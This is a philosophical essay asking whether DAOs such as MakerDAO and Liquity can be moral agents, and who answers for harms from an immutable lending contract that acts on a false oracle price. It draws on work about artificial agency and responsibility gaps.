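In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor calls anything whose actions have good or bad consequences an ethical impact agent. Even a watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. His examples include a cash machine, which must pay out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can identify the morally relevant facts in many kinds of situation and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict.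 Full ethical agents, such as normal adults, also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things).

Every DAO that handles money belongs in at least the lowest grade, and many reach the next one. Liquity's contracts, for example, use the savers' fund to cover a failing loan before they pass any remaining debt to other borrowers. That order reflects a decision about who should bear losses, and it is built into the code much as the withdrawal limit is built into the cash machine.

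Moor also describes a machine that goes from good to bad without any change in its program. It compares dates using only the last two digits of the year, so it works well until 2000 and gives wrong answers afterwards. Similarly, the same code in MakerDAO's auctions protected borrowers on ordinary days but did not protect them in March 2020.

None of the DAOs described so far runs on code that qualifies as an explicit agent. A contract that cancelled any auction with a single bidder would still be applying a built-in response to a foreseen situation. An explicit agent would have to recognise unfairness in a situation nobody had listed, and decide what to do if cancelling the auction would hurt savers. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, so a contract with many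 such rules could come closer. His preferred test is to ask a machine to justify its decisions and see whether its reasons are as good as a competent person's, but Liquity's contracts cannot give reasons.

Moor does not think the problem of responsibility should delay work on ethical robots. If a robot that is not a full agent behaves badly, people can treat it as the cause of the harm and repair it. That answer works for a DAO with an upgrade key, but the designers of an immutable contract would have to get the code right before releasing it.

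Some philosophers think Moor applies the word "agent" too broadly. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker kinds of agent are not agents at all. The disagreement matters little for those kinds, since Moor doesn't claim that a watch deserves blame.

### Agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders try to describe moral agency without assuming a mind. On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether something has these abilities depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold, and bad if any of them violates it.

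The level at which we describe a DAO can make a large difference to whether it counts as an agent. RAI's contract alone lacks autonomy, since no smart contract can start itself. But RAI as a whole, including the outsiders who profit from sending it messages, keeps going without instructions. Its adaptability also depends on the level of description. From outside, RAI may seem to change its rule because its response depends on past gaps, but its code applies the same formula throughout.

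According to *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023), Floridi and Sanders hold that artificial agents can be the source of good or bad actions but are not fit for blame, because they "lack a psychological component". This makes their account useful for monitoring. A DAO could adopt the threshold that every auction must bring in at least half the market price, and record a violation on 12 March 2020 without asking what anyone intended. The account is less useful for deciding whether MakerDAO owes a borrower an apology.

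*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to their work, uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It also raises the question of whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. An immutable contract with fixed rules never changes itself, so the question does not arise for it.

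### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. A chemical company deciding whether to dump its waste in a river could meet all three conditions.

A voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma suggests that a group's judgement is not just its members' judgements added together. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each own a third of the tokens in a small lending DAO. They agree that it should compensate a borrower if and only if a fault in the system caused her loss and the treasury can afford to pay.

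| | Did a fault cause the loss? | Can the treasury afford it? | Should the DAO pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Chloe** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three holds consistent views, but the majority votes contradict each other. If the DAO votes on every question, it accepts that both conditions for payment hold but refuses to pay. It can avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and having a contract compute the result, but then it pays even though most of its members think it should not.

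The gap widens if they add a third condition, that the borrower was not careless, and only Ana thinks the borrower was careless. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the DAO pays even though all three members now oppose it. List makes the general point in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a group's view on a question can depend on its members' attitudes to other questions as well as to that one. It may then be unfair to blame Ana, Ben and Chloe individually for the payment, since each of them opposed it. A sceptic can answer that they chose the voting procedure and could have foreseen that it might produce such a result.

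Smart contracts suit this procedure well because nobody has to vote for a result they dislike. Unlike this procedure, MakerDAO's ballot on compensation recorded how much voters were willing to pay but not whether they thought the system was at fault.

### When nobody votes

An algorithmically managed DAO does not combine votes to make its ordinary decisions, so the discursive dilemma cannot show that it has views of its own. Its contracts do carry out something like the last step of the procedure, and perhaps nobody involved wants the sale when a contract sells a borrower's collateral. But a mismatch between people's wishes and a result is a sign of agency only if something has formed a judgement in between, since a parking meter can also produce a result that nobody wanted.

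List takes another approach, comparing corporations to AI systems. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A brain can supply these, and he thinks electronics or an organisation's procedures can too. He suggests regarding a corporation as an AI system whose hardware is social. A DAO would have both electronic and social hardware, although List does not discuss DAOs.

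List also explains why the argument that an AI system is an agent doesn't need the voting puzzle. A group's attitudes depend entirely on its members' attitudes and the procedures that combine them, so an argument for group agency has to show that the group's attitudes are not just those of its members. An AI system's states do not depend on human attitudes in that way. Its designers helped to cause those states, as parents help to make their children who they are, but parents are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. If List is right, an organisation could be an agent even if nobody in it voted.

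A DAO would still need to be an agent of some kind, and one with fixed rules is a weak candidate. List's main reason for believing in group agents is that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. RAI can be explained without this, because anyone can calculate its redemption rate by putting the prices into the formula, and adding that RAI wants a stable price does not improve the prediction. Moor, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, recommends treating a machine as if it had beliefs and goals when its design is too complicated to work with, but RAI's formula has only two terms and is simple enough to use directly.

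Agency is also not enough for responsibility. Many animals have beliefs and goals, but List does not regard them as responsible for what they do. In his 2021 version of the conditions, a responsible agent can make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and has control over its choice. He warns against assuming that something meets these conditions merely because no person seems answerable for a harm. A hurricane, for example, is not responsible for the enormous damage it does, even if hardly any human is at fault.

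### The conditions applied to three kinds of DAO

A DAO that votes on its decisions has the best claim to being a moral agent. MakerDAO faced a morally important choice about compensation, its members debated it for months with access to the record of every auction, and they had the power to pay. List follows Pettit in calling an organisation "conversable" if outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons, much as they would challenge an adult. Compliance departments and ethics committees help companies respond to such challenges, and MakerDAO had a forum where people argued for and against compensation.

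It is less clear that the organisation itself, rather than the people in it, made a moral judgement. The ballot produced a percentage, but no finding about fault that MakerDAO would have to apply to the next borrower. Concentrated ownership is also a problem, since only 38 votes settled the matter. If two or three large holders decide everything, their wishes explain what the DAO does, and by List's own reasoning there is no need to treat the DAO as an agent too. The claim that a DAO is a moral agent is stronger when its procedures shape the result, for instance by having members vote on premises or binding them to earlier decisions.

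Liquity's first version, which runs on fixed rules, meets almost none of the conditions for moral agency. Its contracts store a price and a set of debts, which one could call representations, and act on them. But they cannot judge whether a sale is wrong, and no argument could change what they do next. They cannot detect that a borrower is in hospital, because that information is not on the blockchain. They also have no choice in any useful sense, since the same price and debt always lead to the same result.

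Liquity's borrowers, savers and website operators can all reason morally, but they do not decide anything together, so counting them as part of the organisation would not make it a group agent. List denies that the pedestrians on a street form a group agent, and he thinks even workers on strike remain individual agents acting jointly. Liquity AG may well be a group agent, but it cannot control what the contracts now do.

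List mentions moral constraints programmed in advance as one way to give an AI system moral agency, so perhaps Liquity's designers could have built some in. But his own conditions for moral agency seem to require more. A system that applies a constraint does not judge whether the constraint suits the case. If applying one were enough, Moor's cash machine would be a moral agent.

A DAO run by a learning system is harder to assess. Suppose the lending DAO put a trained AI model in charge of its auctions and let borrowers send it messages. The model could take the hospital into account, weigh the borrower's interests against the savers', delay the sale and explain why. In 2021 List thought existing AI systems did not yet meet the conditions, but he saw nothing in electronic hardware that would prevent an AI system from meeting them. Language models can now produce long arguments about right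 and wrong, but a good explanation is evidence of moral judgement only if it is related to why the model acted.

Much would depend on what the model controlled. A learning system that only tuned RAI's redemption rate would have no more moral judgement than the formula it replaced. Even if a model qualified as a moral agent, the DAO might not, just as a club does not become a moral agent by hiring a conscientious treasurer. The model's judgements are easier to regard as the organisation's own if the model makes all the important decisions.

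List concludes from his comparison that regulators should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to bear responsibility. The same should apply to autonomous AI systems, except that legal representatives could take on the responsibility instead. Applied to DAOs, this rule would favour Compound over Liquity's first version, even though some borrowers choose Liquity because no voter can change its rules.

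### Is design a form of manipulation?

Courtenage accepts that companies can be responsible but denies that machines can, at least as people now build them. He compares them to a man who harms his neighbour because of desires that someone secretly planted in his mind. The man does what he wants, but he is not to blame, because another person gave him those desires. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control. Courtenage argues that a machine's design has the same effect, since it determines what the machine aims at and how it chooses. Limiting someone's options is different, because they may still freely want the option they choose.

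Courtenage considers two ways in which a machine might become independent of its designers. Floridi and Sanders regard artificial agents as free partly because their behaviour is not fully determined, but Courtenage replies that the designers decided both to use randomness and to have the machine follow it. Smart contracts have little room for randomness anyway, because every computer on the network has to reach the same result. Courtenage's second possibility is that a machine might rewrite its own program, but it would select changes using standards that came from the original design.

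Companies also have designs, in their charters and policies, but Courtenage makes an exception for them because they consist of people, whose wills the charter did not create. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its members have come to care about the environment. Users and programmers can also change a machine, but they are not parts of it, so their free will does not become the machine's.

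Courtenage does not mention DAOs, but this distinction gives clear answers for most of them. Voting token-holders are parts of MakerDAO roughly as directors are parts of a company, while Liquity's borrowers are more like the users of a machine. MakerDAO could therefore be responsible, and Liquity's contracts would be permanently excused. RAI is a mixed case because its token-holders kept control of the constants and the oracles under the 2022 plan, and Courtenage holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total.

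The comparison with manipulation has a weakness, because somebody interfered with a will the man in the example already had, whereas a contract had no will before its designers wrote it. Courtenage's conclusion about a contract like Liquity's is still correct, but the simpler reason is that the contract cannot make moral judgements.

Courtenage's argument matters more for learning systems. Everyone's values come partly from other people, and he concedes that a machine's design might be general enough to leave room for responsibility. His example is a robot that has the broad goal of making people happy and must learn for itself how to do so. He does not say how general the design would have to be.

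Courtenage also objects that List's approach relies on observable behaviour, which cannot reveal hidden manipulation. This is slightly unfair, because List treats behaviour as evidence of agency and identifies agency with having the right internal states. But List sets no condition on where an agent's goals came from, so the two still disagree.

### Artefacts as moral factors

In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson made the broader claim that computer systems cannot be moral agents, because they lack the mental states needed to intend an action. According to Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014), she and Thomas Powers had called artefacts agents in 2004. On that view, a speed bump is an agent because its designers meant it to slow cars, while a pothole that slows cars is not. Powers and Johnson used the word for practical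 reasons, to draw attention to the consequences of design, and they still held human beings responsible, above all designers.

Johnson's 2006 claim is convincing for an ordinary smart contract. Whether it holds for every artefact depends on whether a machine could have mental states, which philosophers dispute. The claim also doesn't settle the case of a DAO with voters, since they have mental states. A related view is that only conscious beings are fit for blame. Courtenage answers that people boycott a company for polluting a river even though they know the company feels nothing. His answer works for companies, and perhaps for MakerDAO, because a boycott may persuade the people in charge to behave better. A boycott of Liquity's first version would reduce its business but could not change the rules for the remaining borrowers.

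Brey thinks calling artefacts agents hides an important difference. People can argue with a moral agent but not with an artefact such as a speed bump, which they can only build, alter or remove. He reserves "moral agent" for beings that can reason about right and wrong, that others expect to behave morally, and that are responsible for their actions. He calls anything that contributes to a good or bad outcome a "moral factor". A factor is positive or negative in relation to some principle, and intentional if somebody meant it to contribute in that way.

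MakerDAO's crash shows how this could work for a DAO. An example is the principle that borrowers should get back any collateral value left after the debt and the penalty are paid.

| Factor in March 2020 | Effect on borrowers | Intentional or accidental? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between bidders, while it lasted | Positive | Intentional |
| Ten-minute limit on bids | Negative | Probably accidental |
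| No minimum bid | Negative | Probably accidental |
| Congestion on Ethereum | Negative | Accidental |
| Bids of zero | Negative | Intentional |

A list like this helps people find fixes, such as a minimum bid, without first deciding whether MakerDAO is an agent. It also draws attention to the people who could have made those fixes earlier. Brey assigns responsibility only to humans and treats artefacts as factors that some humans may have to answer for.

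"Moral factor" describes Liquity's contracts well, but a DAO with voters could be both a factor and an agent, since Brey counts people and organisations as factors too. He says that only rational adult humans meet the usual definition of a moral agent, which would exclude MakerDAO and every company. However, his arguments are about artefacts, from speed bumps to robots, and not about groups that deliberate. He suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for advanced AI systems that can make moral decisions but lack free will and cannot feel blame. That may be the best available description of a DAO run by a capable model.

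### What anyone could owe a DAO

Whether a DAO can do wrong is a separate question from whether anyone can wrong a DAO. A newborn baby is not responsible for anything but has strong claims on other people. A company may be responsible for an oil spill, yet few people would think it cruel to dissolve the company.

List explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of rights. He calls a university's rights to own buildings and sign contracts derivative, because it has them to help it do useful work. Human beings have non-derivative rights because they matter in themselves. List proposes that nothing can have non-derivative rights unless it is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that thing, or could become so. On this view, a DAO could have derivative rights, perhaps including those of a legal person, if they served the interests of beings who matter in themselves.

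List sees good reasons to think that neither corporations nor conventional computers are conscious. Drawing on integrated information theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, he argues that consciousness occurs only in systems that combine information very densely and with a great deal of internal feedback, as a mammal's cortex does. A blockchain looks like a poor candidate because the many computers that run each contract all repeat the same calculation, and adding more of them doesn't make the system more integrated. List presents his claim about consciousness as empirical, and it could turn out to be wrong. If a conscious AI model ever ran a DAO, people might have duties to the model, but that would not mean they had duties to the DAO's contracts and treasury.

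So anyone proposing to shut down a DAO like MakerDAO or Liquity needs to consider the interests of its users, but not any interests of the DAO itself. The users have ether in the contracts and may have no way to get it back except through them.

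## Who is to blame for a harm that nobody chose?

A DAO that runs on fixed rules is not a moral agent, so anyone it harms has to look for someone responsible among the people who built it, kept it running or profited from it. Each of them may have a good excuse. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems answerable but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

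Suppose the invented lending DAO receives a false price, although nobody is trying to take its borrowers' money. With ether at $1,900, the borrower who owes $12,000 against 10 ether has $19,000 of collateral, which is more than the $18,000 the contract requires. But the DAO's oracle takes its price from one small exchange. One night a customer there sells a lot of ether in a hurry, and the price on that exchange drops to $1,750 for a few minutes while ether still trades at $1,900 everywhere else. The oracle passes on the lower price, and the contract auctions the ether of 400 borrowers. If the penalty is 13% of the debt, as at MakerDAO in 2020, and bidders pay the true market price, this borrower loses $1,560. If they pay only $1,750 for each ether, she loses $3,060.

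### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers agree that a person deserves blame for a harm only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it could happen. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, explains why both conditions are harder to define than they look. Some philosophers say a person has control if she intended the result. Others say her behaviour must come from her own psychological mechanisms, which must respond to moral reasons.

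Philosophers also disagree about when someone "should have known". Perhaps the programmer never considered what would happen if one exchange went wrong. According to Goetze, Michael Zimmerman would blame him only if his ignorance resulted from an earlier act that he knew was wrong, such as skipping a review he owed his colleagues. George Sher would blame him even without such an act if the ignorance came from his character, such as from habitual carelessness.

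In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines leave both conditions unmet. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. A person who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The manufacturer hands over control through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. No manual can describe this for a machine that changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias imagines a lift that has learned the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this. Such a machine also learns by trial and error, so its designer has to allow some errors.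 Matthias concludes that society must either do without learning machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army of its limits, which would shift responsibility to whoever sends it into battle. More importantly, they could not predict or control what a machine that learns and chooses would do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, like an officer who fires long-range artillery, but blaming him becomes less fair the more the weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to be responsible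 themselves. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

Neither argument applies directly to a fixed smart contract. The lending contract only divides one number by another, and that calculation doesn't change. Matthias writes that errors in conventional programs are always the programmer's. Sparrow says that if something with little or no autonomy contributes to a harm, any responsibility lies with the person who put it in position.

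The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias more broadly, as holding that people become less responsible as they become less able to intervene. That version would cover an immutable contract. But being unable to stop a machine is different from being unable to predict it. Anyone can calculate what an immutable contract will do at a given price, yet nobody can prevent it, whereas the building's owner can switch off a lift whose behaviour he cannot predict. Matthias's account of ordinary machines also assumes that an operator takes over control from the manufacturer, but nobody takes over when the deployer of a smart contract gives up the upgrade key.

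### Four kinds of responsibility

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that responsibility gaps can arise even without machine learning, as when bureaucracies and companies spread decisions over so many people that each may have an excuse. The paper distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing for different reasons. It does not discuss DAOs, so the right-hand column below extends its scheme to the false price.

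| Kind | What it involves | How it could go missing here |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, because of what one intended, knew or controlled | Everyone concerned has a reasonable excuse |
| **Moral accountability** | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | Nobody can say why the oracle relied on one exchange |
| **Public accountability** | Officials explaining themselves to a forum that can question and judge them | Borrowers have nowhere to put their questions |
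| **Active responsibility** | Working in advance to prevent harm and promote shared values | The programmers regard prices as someone else's job |

Public accountability is the hardest kind to apply to a lending DAO, because its definition covers politicians and civil servants, and the DAO is a private business. However, public offices have changed in a similar way to lending. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how welfare officials used to meet claimants and had some discretion. When governments computerised the work, much of this discretion passed to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whom claimants never see. A lending DAO likewise has programmers where a bank has a loan officer. Its duty to answer the public's questions is probably weaker, though, because a borrower can usually find another lender, while a claimant cannot choose another welfare office.

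In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) objects to putting all four under one name. For him, a gap is a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under our theories and how much we strongly intuit there should be. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, since nobody reasonably expects a culprit, but the borrower's expectation is reasonable, because a loan officer who sold her ether because of a wrong price would at least have had to explain himself. Da Silva points out that better explanations might improve public accountability and still leave nobody to blame. He is right that solving one problem need not solve the others, but this is also a reason to ask about them separately, since someone who deserves no blame for the false price may still owe the borrower an explanation.

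### Who did what before the sale

Suppose the loan contracts are immutable, but token-holders can replace the oracle by a vote that takes a week, much as Reflexer's 2022 plan left control of RAI's oracles to its token-holders. Suppose also that the author did not make the code compare the price with a second source. The auditor, whom the deployer paid to check the code, listed the reliance on one exchange as a minor risk. The token-holders approved this oracle because it was cheap.

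| Role | What they controlled | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| **Author** | The code, including any check on the price | That price feeds sometimes fail, though not when |
| **Deployer** | Whether to release the contract, and with which settings | The same, and the risk in the auditor's report |
| **Auditor** | What the report said | The code's weak points, probably better than anyone |
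| **Oracle operator** | Which exchange to use, and whether to hold back odd prices | That one large sale can move the price on a small exchange |
| **Token-holder** | A vote on the oracle, worth as much as their tokens | Whatever the audit and the forum discussion revealed |
| **Liquidity provider** | Whether to deposit money for the DAO to lend | That the DAO sells collateral automatically |
| **User** | How much to borrow and how much spare collateral to keep | That a price fall could cost her the ether |

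The oracle operator is the most likely to be at fault. He could have used several exchanges, or withheld a price that no other exchange confirmed, and people in his business know that prices in small markets are volatile. He might argue that he promised only to report the price on that exchange, and did so accurately. If his agreement with the DAO says this, the people who accepted that promise bear more of the blame.

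The author's code ran exactly as he intended, so his culpability depends on whether leaving out the check was careless. He can hardly claim that nobody had thought of bad prices, since Liquity's designers provided a backup oracle. The deployer had read about the risk and released the contract anyway, which shifts responsibility towards the deployer by Sparrow's reasoning about disclosed limits. Both also had more active responsibility than anyone else, because nobody could correct the loan contracts after release.

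The auditor could not stop the release, but he is still to blame if a competent colleague would have called the risk serious, because his rating of "minor" may have reassured the deployer and the voters. Even if the rating was reasonable, he owes the borrowers his reasons for it, because an auditor's report is useful only if other people can rely on it.

Public accountability fits the token-holders best, because they have continuing power over borrowers who have no vote, and they can answer questions in a forum. They also share active responsibility, because they could have replaced the oracle at any time before the sale. Their culpability varies widely. Someone with 30% of the tokens who pushed for the cheap oracle is far more culpable than someone with three tokens who voted against it. A small holder who ignored the vote had almost no control, but perhaps failed in a minor duty to pay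 attention.

Liquidity providers helped cause the harm by funding the loans, but they chose neither the code nor the oracle. They are culpable only if they knew that the DAO was reckless. Their active responsibility amounts to taking some care about where they put their money. If the contract gave them a share of the penalties, they have a good reason to return it because the money came from a mistake, not because they did anything wrong.

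The borrower kept only $1,000 of spare collateral and would have been safe with more. But the risk was to herself and within the DAO's limits, so she doesn't have to answer to anyone for it. Neither that risk nor her acceptance of the code excuses anyone else.

The usual list of roles leaves out the outsider whose program triggered the sale to make a profit. He had the best chance of noticing the error as it happened. He could have seen on any other exchange that ether was trading at $1,900, and he could have stopped his program. That the program was running unattended is a weak excuse, because he decided to run it that way. If he noticed the false price and carried on because it was profitable, there is no culpability gap, although he was only one of the people who made the sale possible.

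### Tracing the blame to an earlier decision

When the sale happens, the deployer can truthfully say that he has no power over it. One reply is to look at the moment when he gave up that power. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, makes this argument about AI using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He can't control the car during the seizure, but he knew he might have one, could weigh the risk, and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that he is responsible, and so is an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon or a person who travels in a self-driving car. The kinds of accident are familiar, even though nobody can predict the particular one.

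The chapter does not discuss DAOs, but its argument applies almost unchanged to the deployer. He knew that price feeds fail and could have delayed the release, but he went ahead. He gave up the upgrade key on purpose, so no longer having it does not free him from responsibility, just as fainting does not free the driver.

However, the driver could have avoided the danger by taking a bus, without leaving anyone else worse off, whereas keeping an upgrade key has its own dangers, since whoever holds it might abuse it or have it stolen. The deployer may therefore have had good reasons for giving it up. Tracing shows that he is the right person to ask about the decision, but he deserves blame only if it was a bad one.

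The chapter also accepts that a gap can remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Whether there is a gap then depends largely on how one describes what the deployer foresaw. He certainly foresaw that a price might be wrong. The case is less clear for a programming error that specialists had searched for and missed, as in The DAO in 2016. He foresaw that the code might contain some error, but every programmer foresees that about every program. If this were enough, tracing would make programmers responsible for every fault in anything they released, however careful they had been. It seems more reasonable to ask whether a careful person would have taken precautions against that particular kind of failure. A second price source is a standard precaution, so tracing works well for the false price.

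### Too many responsible people

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that an abundance of people are responsible for harms caused by AI, and that the real difficulty is how to deal with so many. He understands responsibility as answerability, and holds that a person has to answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did everything she should have.

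Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. He supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A father who has to miss a promised trip to the beach should take his children the next day, or at least apologise. Similarly, a driver who had a duty to avoid accidents and caused one should do the next best thing, which includes answering the parents' questions. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise this strict kind of answerability. Shoemaker, for example, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about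 his judgement.

Each person's answerability does not shrink when more people share it. If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, both are fully responsible for his death. Kiener says that when people each contribute a small part to a harm, all of them must still answer for it, although those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to do so and victims may properly approach them first.

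On this view the author, the deployer, the auditor and the oracle operator must all answer to the borrower, even if each was careful, because guarding against such failures was part of their work. The liquidity providers probably need not, since it is hard to see what duty they had to check prices. In Kiener's treatment of backup causes, only the people who actually bring about a harm have to answer for it. The outsider who triggered the sale therefore cannot excuse himself on the grounds that a rival's program would have done it a second later. It is still arguable whether he had a duty to check the price first.

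This gives the borrower many people to question, which may be most of what she wants, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. If they all answer that they took reasonable care, the culpability gap is no smaller. Da Silva similarly says it isn't obvious that explanations can fill such a gap where people feel a need for redress.

### Answering without being to blame

Goetze accepts that nobody may be to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its designers must still take responsibility for it. He calls this idea moral entanglement. When a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin, the parents apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. They did nothing wrong, but it would be strange if they only expressed disapproval, as a stranger at the next table might. They have a special connection to the child, and Goetze thinks computing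 professionals have a similar connection to the systems they create.

He prefers entanglement to several other solutions. A law can make someone pay without showing that they are morally responsible. A professional code can make the programmer answerable, but it may seem arbitrary unless it explains why. Entanglement gives a reason that most people already accept in family life. It also requires developers who take credit for a system's success to accept responsibility for its failures, which seems fair to ask of DAO founders who have given interviews about how reliable their DAO is.

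For the false price, taking responsibility could mean a public explanation, a contribution to the borrowers' losses, and a warning to everyone still using the contract. The comparison with parents is imperfect, because parents can also correct their child, while programmers cannot correct an immutable contract. But programmers can still apologise and help clean up. A more serious weakness is that Goetze applies entanglement to computing professionals, so a programmer who worked on the contract for two weeks might owe the borrowers more than an investor who made a fortune from it. Goetze also mentions that people apologise for bigoted relatives, so perhaps a founder or a large investor could be entangled with a DAO without having written any of its code.

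### Deciding in advance who will answer

One of Sparrow's critics, Schulzke, argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command offers a way to determine who is responsible for autonomous weapons, because it already distributes responsibility. Officers who approve a weapon, set its limits or order its use would each answer for their own decisions.

A DAO has no such hierarchy. The oracle operator takes no orders from the auditor and may not know who the auditor is. However, the people who set up a DAO could publish a list before the release of who answers for the code, the settings and the choice of oracle. This would also reduce the active responsibility gap, because whoever wrote the code could no longer assume that somebody else was looking after the prices.

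In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous robot does. Sparrow worried that the commanding officer would suffer for acts he could not control, but a volunteer has less reason to complain. In a DAO, the founder or a foundation could make such a promise to borrowers. Borrowers would then have someone who has to explain a false price and, if the promise includes money, pay them. The promise would not make the founder culpable for the false price, since agreeing to be guilty does not make a person guilty.

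### Can people accept a gap?

Another response is to accept the gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this as long as engineers keep the risk as low as they can, and Simpson and Müller think it could accept some AI failures on the same terms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the dispute is partly about which precautions would be reasonable for AI.

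That objection is weaker against a fixed contract, which resembles a bridge more than a learning system does. Engineers can feed the contract false prices before release and watch what happens. Once they agree on what a careful test includes, a deployer who skipped it would be to blame, and only the remaining accidents would be nobody's fault. Matthias observes that society often spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. A DAO could do the same with a small charge on every loan.

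The Cambridge chapter gives another reason not to worry. People assign blame partly to prevent a harm from recurring and partly to affirm that the victim matters. The chapter argues that programmers can often achieve the first aim by repairing the system, and that other practices, such as funerals, can express respect for a victim. This is less reassuring for an immutable contract, which nobody can repair. If the token-holders could not replace the oracle either, the next false price from that exchange would cause the same sales. The builders could release a safer version, but existing borrowers would have to repay their loans to move to it. So if nobody feels responsible for such a contract before it is released, blaming someone later cannot make up for that by getting the contract repaired.

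### When the author is anonymous or dead

Many people in this field publish code under invented names. A useful comparison from the Cambridge chapter is stepping in chewing gum on the street. Whoever dropped the gum deserves a reprimand but is long gone. We don't know who that person is, whereas in a responsibility gap there is no responsible person to find. An anonymous author who left out an obvious check is therefore still culpable, as tracing correctly implies, but the borrower can do very little with that verdict.

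An author who uses an invented name can sometimes still answer for a harm. He may have used the name for years, and he can prove that a message is his by signing it with the credential he used for the contract. He can explain himself on a forum and send the borrowers ether without saying who he is. If he is willing, he can therefore largely do what Kiener and Goetze ask while staying anonymous. If he stays silent, Kiener would regard his silence as a further wrong because it disrespects the borrowers, but they have no way to make him speak.

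People can still blame a programmer who has died, but he cannot explain his choice of settings, apologise or compensate anyone. Moral entanglement requires a living person who can take responsibility. Kiener's abundance of responsibility helps a little, because the auditor or the oracle operator may still be alive to answer for their own parts. But they cannot speak for the programmer, and an immutable contract could still be running after they have all died.

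An arrangement made in advance is the best way to deal with both problems. A company or foundation can answer for a decision after everyone who took part in it has left, and it can keep records of why they made it. But it can do this only while it has the funds and the will to continue, and a foundation can close while the contract keeps running. People who write immutable contracts know that they will die, so a responsible one would at least publish their reasons and the limits they knew about, and might leave money that harmed borrowers can access.

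### When thousands each contributed a little

If each of the 400 borrowers lost $1,560, they lost $624,000 in total. If 5,000 token-holders with equal votes approved the cheap oracle, each after a minute's thought, an equal share of that loss is about $125 per voter. Giving the decision only a minute's thought is a small fault, and no single voter did anything that seems to match the total damage.

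Philosophers disagree about whether this is a gap. They often discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. The Cambridge chapter calls this a "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible and it is hard to find out how responsible each of them is. Da Silva reports that Philip Pettit treats the same disaster as a gap, because the blame that individuals deserved added up to less than the deaths seemed to require. On Pettit's view, there is also a gap in the case of the 5,000 voters. Zimmerman, whose view Kiener adopts, holds that responsibility can't be divided like a pie, so dividing $624,000 by 5,000 would not measure how responsible each voter is.

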